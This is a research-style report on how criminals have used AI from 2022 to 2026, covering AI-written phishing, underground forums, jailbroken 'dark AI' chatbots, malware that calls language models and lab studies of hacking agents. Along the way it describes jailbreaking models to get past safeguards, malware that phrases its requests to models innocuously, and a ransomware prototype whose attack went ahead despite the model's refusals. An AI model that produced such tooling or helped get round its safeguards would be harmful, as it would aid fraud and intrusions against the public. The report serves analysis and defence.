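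Researchers can estimate a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on emails from before ChatGPT's release, when AI wrote very few of them, but the rate may be different for later emails. A criminal who copies a bank's real notice may now be copying text that the bank wrote with AI, and one who writes a scam without AI may still use it to correct the grammar. The detector could flag both emails as AI-written, although AI did little or nothing to make the fraud work.

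These problems make any single percentage doubtful. However, a false-alarm rate of a few percent could not explain the higher estimates, so criminals were probably using AI to write a noticeable minority of fraudulent emails by 2025.

### Have victims lost more?

Reported US losses from business email compromise rose from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.05 billion in 2025, an increase of roughly 11%, which is about the same as inflation. If AI-written emails were much better at extracting money, losses should have risen faster as criminals adopted them. AI may still have increased some losses while better defences reduced others, but a large overall effect on this type of fraud seems unlikely.

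Phishing emails have increased by 4,151% since ChatGPT's release, according to a figure from the security company SlashNext that Hoxhunt cites. Hoxhunt's own count of phishing emails that got past filters rose by only 49% from 2022. The difference suggests that filters stopped most of the extra emails. Neither count shows how much of the increase AI caused.

Better writing may also help little with the main obstacles to these frauds. According to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025), business email compromise typically begins when a criminal takes over a real account. The criminal can then join an existing conversation, where the other person already trusts the sender, and an ordinary sentence with new bank details may be enough to divert a payment.

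Microsoft also reports that criminals quickly took up ClickFix, a trick that persuades people to copy a harmful command and run it on their own computers. Its use surged from November 2024, and it accounted for 47% of the break-in attempts that Microsoft's Defender Experts team reported to customers over the year, compared with 35% for phishing. ClickFix does not depend on AI. Criminals can evidently change their methods within months when a new one is profitable, so the slower and less certain growth of AI-written phishing seems to be due more to its modest benefit than to criminals' unfamiliarity with it.

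Mai and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether language models offer fraudsters much beyond what they can already find online. They asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonating chief executives and identity theft, and graded the responses from 1 to 6 for information and for usable material. For usable material, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. Models retrained to remove their safeguards gave ready-to-use material, or better, in 22.5% of responses. The researchers concluded that the uplift was fairly small without a serious effort to get around safeguards. They did not measure time saved, which may be the larger benefit to a criminal who already knows how to commit fraud.

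The evidence is therefore more consistent with language models replacing older ways of writing phishing messages than with their causing a wave of new losses. Criminals who once copied a template can now ask a chatbot for one, with better grammar and in more languages. Chatbots should most help criminals who write individually to many victims or work in a language they speak badly, but national loss figures are too broad to separate out the losses these groups cause.

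### The 54% in Microsoft's report

A widely repeated statistic from Microsoft's October 2025 report seems to contradict this. Microsoft wrote that phishing emails automated with AI had a click rate of 54%, while ordinary ones had a rate of 12%. A reader could easily take this for a measurement of real attacks, because Microsoft screens 5 billion emails a day and the sentence appears in a passage about how phishing had changed over the past year.

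The 54% click rate in Microsoft's report is the result of Heiding's trial. Both of the report's click rates match the paper by Heiding and colleagues, as does Microsoft's claim in the same paragraph that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The paragraph's endnote leads to that paper, but it is placed after the profit claim and mentions only profit, so even a reader who looks it up may not realise that the click rates have the same source. In a shorter version of the report, Microsoft printed the 54% next to a statistic about 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, which it had monitored itself.

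Other publications then presented the figure as a fact about everyday behaviour. PC Gamer ran the headline *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones*. Paubox's *Microsoft: AI makes phishing 4.5x more effective and far more profitable* stated that the report had "measured" the 54%, and that emails "written manually" got 12%. In the trial, the email that a human expert wrote also got 54%, and the 12% was the result for the edited spam.

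The 54% click rate in a Microsoft report, and in several articles about that report, comes from about 14 university volunteers who clicked on a link that researchers had sent them. The figure isn't evidence that criminals had adopted AI phishing, though people could now cite the report and articles as proof that they had.

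## What criminals said and bought on underground forums, 2022 to 2026

On underground forums, criminals discuss which AI tools they tried, what they paid and why many of them gave up. Click rates and email counts show little about these choices.

Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of these discussions since ChatGPT's release, following them up to July 2026. Dupont and colleagues included more exclusive forums in 2025, and *All the Pieces Matter!* covers the fraud communities on Dread. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues also bought and tested the chatbots that sellers were advertising to criminals.

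### Finding AI in 100 million posts

Hughes and colleagues searched their collection for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "model", and kept the threads (posts together with their replies) that began after ChatGPT's release. They found 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. The search was deliberately wide, and a single post containing the word "model" could bring in a whole thread, so the total is not a count of conversations about AI.

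They then used a topic model, a program that groups texts by subject. It found 122 topics, 11 of which the researchers identified as about AI. None of the 11 ever had more than 100 threads in a month. These counts understate interest in AI because the program leaves out threads that fit no group. On six forum boards devoted to AI, it left out 43.7% of the threads.

Two researchers read 3,203 forum threads to learn what people were doing with AI. They took 300 at random and 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 by searching for discussion of "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write it. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. The rest were long and detailed, but they were mostly about coding and did not represent the threads as a whole. In the other two samples, different uses were far more common.

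### Spam, bots and romance fraud

Forum members used AI mostly in petty moneymaking schemes that already depended on automation. Some used it for search spam, which involves filling websites with cheap articles, pushing the sites up Google's rankings and collecting advertising money. Others used chatbots to write e-books for sale or to make automated social media accounts look less mechanical. Such schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual editing.

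Romance fraudsters used AI to write messages, produce pictures of people who don't exist and get past identity checks when opening fake accounts. One seller of sexual content claimed to answer customers with voice messages in a cloned voice. Others were doubtful. When members discussed copying a successful AI-generated "influencer", one bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 imitators would fail, arguing that the original's success had come from advertising and fake followers.

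On hacking, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw or make malware harder to detect. They saw almost no discussion of AI for ransomware or for managing networks of infected computers. The people who used chatbots for ordinary programming could mostly program already, and used them in place of web searches and cheat sheets. Beginners got little from chatbots because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong, and they could download working ready-made scripts instead.

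### What changed in 2026

For the update, the researchers enlarged the sample to 175,290 threads, through 10 July 2026, and read 575 of them. From January, criminals on the forums used Claude for coding on a large scale, starting at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Forum members still used it mostly for the general programming that any online business needs.

A language model had picked 548 of those 575 threads, so the 2026 figure depends even more than earlier ones on a method that over-represents coding. The rise is probably real, because a simple count of threads mentioning Claude also climbed quickly in early 2026, and a large share of the accounts Anthropic banned had been used to write malware. Criminals had therefore come close to using AI routinely for coding a little over three years after ChatGPT's release.

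AI does not seem to have made many forum members rich. Members announced finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Freelance programmers reported falling prices, and some fraudsters were still topping up their income with low-paid manual work. Members discussed agents mostly for dull administrative tasks and for running bots. Some criminals earned money from AI by cheating other criminals with fake offers of cheap access to Claude, which became common enough for forum members to notice.

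### What silence on a forum can mean

Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory studies are a poor guide to adoption, and the findings on hacking fit that argument. But the researchers did not test it by following particular demonstrations, and some forum members do use text generation and voice cloning, which were also demonstrated in laboratories. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a successful demonstration is little help in predicting whether criminals will adopt that technique or another one.

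Much of their case also rests on what they did not find. They reason that useful techniques normally produce a trade in tools, guides and support, so a technique that was transforming cybercrime should have left traces on the forums. This reasoning works well for anything a criminal can profitably sell, but poorly for a method that earns more when kept secret.

A fall in discussion is also ambiguous. Talk of dark AI declined after early 2024, and the researchers conclude that the products had disappointed people. Talk of writing articles automatically also declined, but they suggest that this method had worked and no longer needed discussing. Both readings are plausible, but they depend on what the posts said, because the number of posts alone could not show whether a tool had disappointed people or worked.

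The study's most serious limit is that it covers only forums anyone can join. It leaves out invitation-only groups and large gangs that talk privately, and some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Hughes and colleagues say their data offer little direct insight into deepfake fraud against companies, which seems to be the work of more professional groups. For example, the gang that took $25 million from Arup could have used AI every day without appearing in the sample.

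Dupont and colleagues found 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 and kept 163, from 21 forums. Of these, 73 came from XSS and Exploit, which vet new members or admit them by invitation. Dupont and colleagues judged that even on these two forums, criminals were still at a stage of "experimental curiosity".

Members of these forums were more inventive than those in the larger study. Some discussed rehearsing a fraud on a chatbot before trying it on a company, giving call-centre scammers live suggestions, or letting an agent negotiate with ransomware victims. Exploit opened an AI section in March 2025 after members asked for one, and one member called AI an integral part of their work. Others complained that AI wrote unreliable code. These discussions make it less likely that elite criminals had secretly moved far ahead by mid-2025, but skilled people can stay silent even on a closed forum,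 and the study ends before the change of January 2026.

### Where fraudsters talk about AI

*All the Pieces Matter!* examines which steps of a fraud people discuss in connection with AI. It covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine Dread communities between February 2018 and January 2026, grouped by the step of the fraud each community deals with.

| Step of the fraud | AI mentions | Share of all posts and comments |
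|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extracting the money | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community accounts for 682 of the mentions (62%), while the communities for the last two steps account for only eight between them. Those two communities are small, which partly explains the low count. If their members had mentioned AI as often as people discussing fraud techniques, there would have been about 30 mentions, or about 17 at the rate of the stolen-card communities. They do mention AI less often, but the gap in rates is smaller than the gap in raw counts. Forged identity, also a later step, has the same rate as fraud techniques.

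There are at least two explanations. Chatbots may help people learn and prepare more than they help them empty a bank account, or people who carry out frauds may arrange the details in private messages. Posts in the communities for forged identity and for carrying out frauds often read like short sales notices and attract few replies, which fits the second explanation. But people discussing how to launder money reply to each other more than anyone else in the study, so a general reluctance to talk is unlikely to explain why they hardly mention AI.

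### WormGPT and its successors

Dark AI is the part of this market where researchers could check sellers' claims by buying the product. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums from November 2022 to October 2023 and found 14 services. The study's widely quoted total of 212 also includes 198 chatbots people had set up on the public websites Poe and FlowGPT. The number of commercial products was small, although it grew quickly in the summer of 2023.

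WormGPT, the most famous of these tools, sold for €109 a month. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments made to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. The money arrived in 84 transactions, so if each transaction was one purchase, at most 84 customers paid through those addresses. Some may have received nothing, since the researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never got access to any of them. WormGPT's revenue is evidence that people wanted such a tool, but not that they used one.

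The team obtained nine services and gave them requests copied from the sellers' advertisements. The table shows the seven priced in dollars.

| Product | Price in 2023 | Code that compiled and escaped antivirus detection | Phishing emails that were readable and passed a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 63% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | 52% | 67% |
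| Evil-GPT | $10 once | 52% | 27% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 19% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% |

More expensive services were not reliably better. Lin and colleagues asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software. Of the 50 results, 22 compiled, but none of those 22 worked, and most only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it.

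The dark AI products also wrote poor phishing emails. When 83 people judged a mixture of messages, they identified the dark AI emails as phishing 78% of the time, compared with 69% for phishing emails from before the chatbot era. The researchers had removed the senders' addresses, so the test compared only the content. By that measure, the uplift from these products in 2023 was negative. Ordinary chatbots did much better in that year's phishing trials, which suggests that the weakness was in these products rather than in language models generally.

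Most of the services sold access to somebody else's model, which the seller had either jailbroken or chosen because it had few restrictions. This left them dependent on the companies whose rules they were breaking, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. WormGPT had already closed, and its operators blamed media attention. The developers of one much-publicised service, which Hughes and colleagues do not name, admitted that anyone could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

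In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a Trend Micro study of the market at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots still using the WormGPT name after the original product was gone, probably with no connection to it. One website claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors for a new version. KawaiiGPT, which appeared in reports in November 2025, was free and relied on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2. Xanthorox cost $300 a month and supposedly ran its own model on its own computers, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that it was passing requests to mainstream models such as Google's.

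Buyers were growing suspicious of dark AI products. In the 2025 discussions, Dupont and colleagues counted 27 of them, 21 of which were mentioned only once or twice. Forum members dismissed several as scams, and some feared that a seller could read their requests or take data they had stolen.

### What safeguards did

If dark AI is mostly a jailbroken version of a mainstream model, its quality depends on how well AI companies prevent jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had early success with jailbreaks but grew frustrated after late 2024, when a new one usually lasted a few days or a week. The methods members shared in 2026 were increasingly elaborate. The researchers conclude that safeguards slow criminals down and make it hard to build a large operation on a mainstream chatbot, though a determined person can still get around them.

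Monitoring may also deter criminals. In the study by Dupont and colleagues, experienced forum members warned others that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and advised them to remove anything revealing from their questions. Having to disguise every request makes an AI tool less convenient to use, and convenience is its main attraction.

This protection has two gaps. Much of what criminals ask for is harmless in itself, such as a script that sorts emails or the text of a website, so a chatbot has no reason to refuse. Criminals can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A jailbreak for a downloaded model keeps working because the developer can't update that copy remotely. The security company ReliaQuest reports that forum users increasingly choose these models, accepting weaker performance in return for privacy and reliability. In the discussions that Hughes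 and colleagues read, people complained that the models were slower and much less capable. That disadvantage should shrink as open-weight models improve.

Prices offer a rough check on safeguards for images. In 2023 a forum member charged $1 for each fake nude picture of a real woman, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that such prices could indicate how hard the pictures are to make. By the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found some services making such pictures for free, so by that measure the barrier to making them had nearly disappeared. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than AI-assisted hacking.

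### Why a working technique may not spread

*Silicon den*, a 2021 paper by Ross Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, offered an explanation before ChatGPT existed. It treats a cybercrime as a start-up business, which needs the right conditions to begin and barriers to entry that newcomers can overcome. The business then needs a way to grow, and can run into bottlenecks, effective defenders or a saturated market.

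Nobody will invest in a criminal start-up, so a gang has to pay for experiments out of its own profits. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, compares this to running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A small gang cannot lose money on AI for years while it works out how to use it, as a legitimate company can.

Most criminals also have little reason to experiment. Security economists call attackers work-averse if they put in no more effort than the crime requires and keep using a tool until it stops making money. Criminals can already use ready-made scripts, website templates and rented services for most of the technical work, just as spammers paid workers to solve CAPTCHAs. AI has to beat these options by enough to justify the effort of switching.

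Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that people call almost every cybercrime incident sophisticated, including very ordinary ones, because those involved have incentives to present it that way. Anyone who believes those descriptions will overestimate how much criminals need advanced technology.

Search spam shows how the six stages work. The middle column gives the general question, and the last column applies it to the forum evidence from Hughes and colleagues.

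| Stage | Question | AI-written search spam |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What makes the scheme possible? | Advertisers pay for visitors, website templates are easy to get, and anyone can use a chatbot. |
| Barriers to entry | What keeps newcomers out? | Writing hundreds of pages used to take time or paid writers. A chatbot does it in minutes. |
| Pathways to scale | How can it grow? | One person can turn a public list of local businesses into hundreds of pages. |
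| Bottlenecks | What slows growth? | Somebody still has to edit the pages and build up each site's reputation. |
| Defenders | Who fights back, and how well? | Google pushes down low-quality sites. After its update of March 2024, members asked how anyone's AI-written blog was still growing. |
| Saturation | What sets the limit? | Rivals use the same chatbots, and many readers now get answers from AI without visiting a website. |

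AI almost removed the second stage and made the third much easier. It did little about bottlenecks or defenders, and it made saturation worse. Suppose a spammer has 200 pages that each earn $2 a month, or $400 in all. If competition and lost readers cut that to 40 cents a page, the spammer needs 1,000 pages to earn the same $400. AI can write the other 800, but they add to the glut that lowered earnings per page. Spammers can then use AI heavily while their profits stay flat, and a test of how well a model writes would have predicted only the heavy use.

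Romance fraudsters described a similar limit. They said lonely people were turning to chatbots for company, and those who still talked to strangers online had become warier. One forum member advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise this and charge more.

On forums where people admire technical skill, some members look down on anyone who relies on AI, and others worry that it is eroding their own abilities. Beginners often join as much for company as for knowledge, so a chatbot is a poor replacement for a forum.

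### The vendors' view and a forecast from 2024

Security companies describe faster change. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that criminal use of AI has moved from experimentation to "industrialization" and that the barrier to entry has collapsed. Sophos reports that sellers offer access to several AI models at once, that buyers quickly show interest, and that new forum channels about AI keep appearing.

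Both accounts can be right, because much of this evidence concerns what is for sale, while the forum studies looked for signs that buyers were succeeding with it. Sophos also describes a knowledge gap among buyers, who ask each other for help with basic setup. This fits the complaints from beginners that Hughes and colleagues read.

The Trend Micro study is more cautious in its details than in its headline. The market for criminal chatbots had settled around a few established sellers, and the basic method was still to jailbreak a commercial model. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted that malware that uses AI to generate its own code would become common. They mention a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude, but warn that ordinary criminals may not have the same needs or skill. Their best evidence for industrialization is the spread of cheap deepfakes, although one of their main examples,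 fake job applicants from North Korea, is also a state operation.

In 2024, Trend Micro forecast that criminals would adopt AI gradually over the next 12 to 24 months. AI coding took off on the forums in January 2026, which is within that period whichever month of 2024 it is counted from. Search spammers had adopted AI earlier, and ransomware gangs had left few signs on the forums of adopting it at all, but there was no sudden transformation. The forecast was right about the direction and broadly right about the pace, so it deserves more credit than predictions of an immediate crime wave or the later "industrialization" headline.

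But the forecast was easy to get right because it put no number on "gradual". Growth from 1% to 5% of criminals would have fitted, as would growth from 10% to 40%. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Dupont proposes measuring the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI. He acknowledges that advertising AI is not the same as adopting it, but a forecast that this share would pass 20% by a given date could be tested.

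## Malware that calls a language model, 2023 to 2026

Most criminals who use AI to make malware ask a chatbot for code, test it and send out the finished file, which runs without further contact with AI. Since 2023, researchers and a few attackers have also built malware that sends requests to a language model while running on the victim's computer. The label "AI-powered malware" covers both kinds, so claims about it are hard to interpret.

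Malware that calls a model can carry a written request instead of finished attack code. The model returns the code and the malware runs it. The next victim's copy may receive different code for the same job, which leaves antivirus signatures less to match. This benefit is only partly new, because malware authors could already disguise their files by packing them. The ability to adapt to whatever the malware finds on a particular computer, without a person directing it, is newer.

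Malware that calls a language model has several drawbacks. The infected computer has to reach the model over the internet, and a connection to an AI service can look suspicious if the program has no reason to use one. Carrying the model inside the malware is rarely practical, since even a fairly small one can take up 14 gigabytes. Commercial services also require an access key, which identifies the customer's account. If the company finds the key and disables it, every copy of the malware that uses it loses access to the model. Attackers can run a model on their own server, but *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026) reports that hackers still tend to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take more expertise and computing power. The model may also refuse a request or return code that doesn't work, with no programmer there to fix it.

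### The two demonstrations

The security company HYAS demonstrated this kind of malware in 2023 with BlackMamba, a keylogger (a program that records what someone types). A language model wrote BlackMamba's code while the program was running. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ransomware 3.0* that HYAS published no evaluation of how well BlackMamba worked.

Raz and colleagues, at New York University, built and tested a much more ambitious prototype. It contains requests in plain English and a small interpreter that can run the code a model sends back. The program first lists the victim's files and has the model pick out the sensitive ones. The model then chooses an attack and writes both the code for it and a ransom note that refers to what it found. If the code fails, the program sends the model the error and gets a corrected version. The model receives only one task at a time,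 so most requests look fairly ordinary. The researchers used no special jailbreak.

The prototype was tested on a personal computer, a company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. Ten sets of 200 to 500 files were prepared for each machine, with ten sensitive files in each set. The tests used two open-weight models from OpenAI, and the table lists the larger model's result first.

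| Test machine | Sensitive files identified | Runs in which the model extracted their contents | Attack | Runs in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 83% / 78% | 2 / 9 of 10 | Copying files to the attacker | 7 / 5 of 10 |
| Company server | 78% / 72% | 1 / 10 of 10 | Encrypting files | 9 / 8 of 10 |
| Industrial controller | 48% / 38% | 4 / 9 of 10 | Destroying files | 10 / 9 of 10 |

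The larger model was better at recognising sensitive files but often refused to extract their contents. Its safeguards therefore had some effect, even though the researchers had downloaded it and no company was monitoring the requests. The refusals did not stop the attack, because the program could encrypt or destroy files that the model had not read.

The experiment began with the malware already running on the victim's computer. Raz and colleagues left out breaking in, evading security software, spreading to other machines, and negotiating and collecting a ransom, which together are a large part of a ransomware gang's work. The models also ran on a separate machine with two powerful graphics cards, which a criminal would have to buy, rent or replace with a commercial service.

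Criminals can lease ransomware from gangs for a subscription or a share of the profits, which is a strong substitute for the prototype. Raz and colleagues note that one such operation, LockBit, accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022. A partner gets a finished program that runs the same way every time, whereas the prototype's encryption failed in three of 20 runs. Raz and colleagues argue that removing the human operator could make smaller victims worth attacking. That is plausible, but they did not test whether such attacks would earn more than leased ransomware.

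### How a university prototype became PromptLock

The New York University team uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during routine testing without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. Researchers at the antivirus company ESET found the files there on 25 August 2025, the date given in ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025). They named the program PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware.

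iTnews writes that ESET took PromptLock for working ransomware made by malicious actors. ESET's own announcement was more careful. ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) said that nobody had seen PromptLock in an actual attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But the headline mentioned neither qualification, and ESET added in a press release that the threat was "very real". Readers could easily conclude that criminals had begun using AI ransomware.

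NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of PromptLock's origin two days after announcing it. On 3 September ESET updated its article to say that the university's prototype closely resembled the PromptLock files. It still called them the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible as a description of the software. But PromptLock is not evidence of criminal adoption, because the supposed first use was the demonstration itself.

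### What attackers have built and used

The prototype continued to appear in lists of threats. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) includes PromptLock among five kinds of malware with new AI capabilities. The entry describes it as a "proof of concept" but does not mention the university. FRUITSHELL, also listed, contains text meant to mislead AI security software but does not call a model itself. Google classed PROMPTFLUX as experimental. Of the five, only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT called a model and appeared in real operations.

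The table adds two families that Google described in 2026. "Test file" means the malware was still in development or was used only for research.

| Malware | What the model does | Who was behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | Writes code for a ransomware attack | University researchers | Test file |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Unknown, possibly criminals | Test file |
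| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LameHug | Writes commands for collecting documents | APT28, a Russian state group | Live operation |
| QUIETVAULT | Helps search for passwords and keys | Not named | Live operation |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that fetches more malware | Unknown, probably one person or a small group | Test file |
| PROMPTSPY | Reads a phone's screen and chooses where to tap | Not named | Working malware, no victims reported |

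Google reports no confirmed loss from any of them. A live operation may well have caused harm, but its existence does not show what the attackers obtained.

PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of real use. Google identified it in June 2025 in attacks on Ukraine, and Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported it in July as LameHug. The malware posed as an image-generation program. While the victim used it, it sent requests to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, through the hosting service Hugging Face. It then ran the commands the model returned and sent the attackers documents and details of the computer. Google believes the keys used to access Hugging Face were stolen.

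An ordinary script could do these simple jobs, so the model probably added little except a way to keep the commands out of the file. APT28 still kept developing the malware, and later versions had more disguises. Even a small chance of avoiding detection may justify the extra work for a spy agency, but a fraud gang would need to earn back what the work cost.

QUIETVAULT steals credentials for GitHub and NPM, services where programmers store and share code, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. The attacker therefore doesn't have to supply the usual model or access key. Because stolen credentials are easy to sell, QUIETVAULT is the best candidate for the first documented criminal use of malware that calls a model. If criminals were behind it, that use came less than three years after BlackMamba. But spies also want credentials, and Google's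 description does not establish who was responsible.

PROMPTFLUX was designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code, hourly in one version, to evade antivirus software. But in the samples Google examined, the developer had switched off the function that would install the new code, and the malware could not break into a device. The malware's file names imitated ordinary software downloads, a common lure among financially motivated criminals. PROMPTFLUX requested the current version of Gemini, so it would have kept working when Google retired an old model, but Google disabled the accounts and other resources it used.

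Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that Google first saw in September 2025. It uses Gemini to write a small program that downloads and starts other malware. Its request to Gemini looks harmless on its own because legitimate software also downloads and runs files. One VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples, apparently to see which ones antivirus products would catch. Google concluded that the developer had limited skill and was probably still testing the idea.

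PROMPTSPY, Android malware that ESET discovered, makes more use of a model's abilities. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), it sends Gemini a description of the buttons and text on the screen, and Gemini returns the place to tap or swipe. PROMPTSPY used this to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps, and its operators could probably give it other goals. A fixed list of taps often fails because screens differ between manufacturers and Android versions, so the model may offer real uplift over a script. Google describes what the malware can do but gives no success rate. It found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

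### The claim that AI was behind 80% of ransomware

In April 2025, a few months before PromptLock appeared, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

Siegel and colleagues reached the figure by labelling eight groups "AI-enabled" and counting every attack by those groups, which made up 2,272 of the 2,811 recorded attacks. The paper does not describe checking whether each attack used AI. By this method, if one member of a gang used a chatbot to translate an email, all of the gang's attacks would count as AI attacks.

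The evidence for the labels was weak. LockBit contributed 815 attacks, and its footnote cites a general overview of the group from the US government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the footnote cites an article warning that the group was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, although the counted attacks took place in 2024. The label for FunkSec was better supported. A security company's report called it an alleged AI-powered group, but it accounted for only 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

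The paper's total of 2,811 attacks in 2024 appears to leave out attacks by every ransomware group except the ten listed in a later table, whose attacks that year add up to exactly 2,811. The table's heading also describes all ten groups as associated with AI, which would raise the share from 80% to 100%.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it gave no evidence for its claims about them, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected in particular that it described Emotet, malware that had disappeared years earlier, as driven by AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his main counter-evidence, that companies investigating real incidents still trace them to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Those findings concern how attackers got in, so they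 don't rule out the use of AI in later steps, but they don't support a figure of 80%.

The paper also treated demonstrations as part of the current threat. It gave BlackMamba and DeepLocker, IBM's 2018 prototype, as examples of how AI was improving attacks, but cited no criminal use of either. It also presented WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although both spread in 2017 by ordinary automation.

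MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and said it was updating it after recent reviews. In response to the criticism, Siegel said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that researchers should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. This is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title that 80% of attacks were AI-driven. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration. MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from its article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. It does not appear to have published a revised version of the paper.

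### How common is it?

Nobody has published a reliable percentage, but malware that calls a model is clearly rare. Google's three reports name five families, not counting the university's prototype, and Google had seen only two of them in live operations. One of those two belonged to a state. By comparison, the ten ransomware groups in the withdrawn paper carried out 2,811 attacks in 2024, and there is no confirmed case of any of these groups using ransomware that called a model as it ran. SoftwareSeni's *AI-powered cybersecurity and the offence-defence arms race* presents JADEPUFFER, a 2026 case, as fully autonomous ransomware, but the case involved an agent conducting the intrusion.

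Google's list is incomplete. Three of the five families call Gemini, whose traffic Google can inspect, and Google is less able to see malware that uses a competitor's model or a criminal's own server. Still, malware that calls a model is easier to find than malware that AI only helped to write, because its file usually contains a prompt and the address of a model, and often an access key. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol looked for similar traces in 2020 and found none. The small number of cases since then is therefore better evidence that such malware is rare than the lack of confirmed cases was for techniques such as SNAP_R, which leave no distinctive traces.

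Anthropic's banned accounts suggest that AI-written malware is much more common than malware that calls a language model, although its share of all malware is also unknown. Google's February report describes COINBAIT, a copy of a cryptocurrency exchange's website that criminals used to steal login details. They probably built it with a commercial AI website builder, and its code contains long explanatory messages typical of AI-written code. In May, Google reported that Russia-linked attackers had used AI to pad malware with harmless code. One program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times.

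Google's May report describes AI use on an "industrial scale" but says that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting. Google's February report found that criminals had made no breakthroughs in developing AI tools. For most of them, a chatbot is useful while they are writing the malware, but once the program works, calling a model for every victim adds a cost and another way to fail.

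## AI agents and AI-found flaws in intrusions, 2024 to 2026

To steal data from a network, an intruder has to find a way in, collect passwords, reach other machines, and pick out and copy the valuable data. Each step depends on what the last one turned up. Fixed scripts handle that badly, so the work has needed skilled, patient people. An AI agent can choose its next step after each result, so it might take over some of this work.

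### Hacking agents in the laboratory

In April 2024, Richard Fang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. One-day vulnerabilities are software flaws that are already public but that many users have not yet fixed, unlike zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about. The team gave an agent public descriptions of 15 one-day flaws and tools for browsing the web and running commands. The agent exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) with GPT-4, but none with GPT-3.5 or any of eight open-weight models.

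The 87% is the share of flaws that the agent exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts worked 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15 flaws, so it was much better at using a known flaw than at finding one. Critics added that exploit code for several of the flaws was already on the web, where the agent could have looked it up. Fang and colleagues estimated the cost at $8.80 per working exploit, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time, but a criminal who downloads somebody else's exploit avoids both costs.

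Brian Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether language models could carry out whole intrusions in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025). They built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, some modelled on real breaches such as the one at the credit agency Equifax. Models that typed their own commands did not fully succeed in any network. The researchers then added a program called Incalmo, which turned a model's general orders, such as to scan a network, into correct commands. With Incalmo, models carried out multistep attacks in nine of the ten networks.

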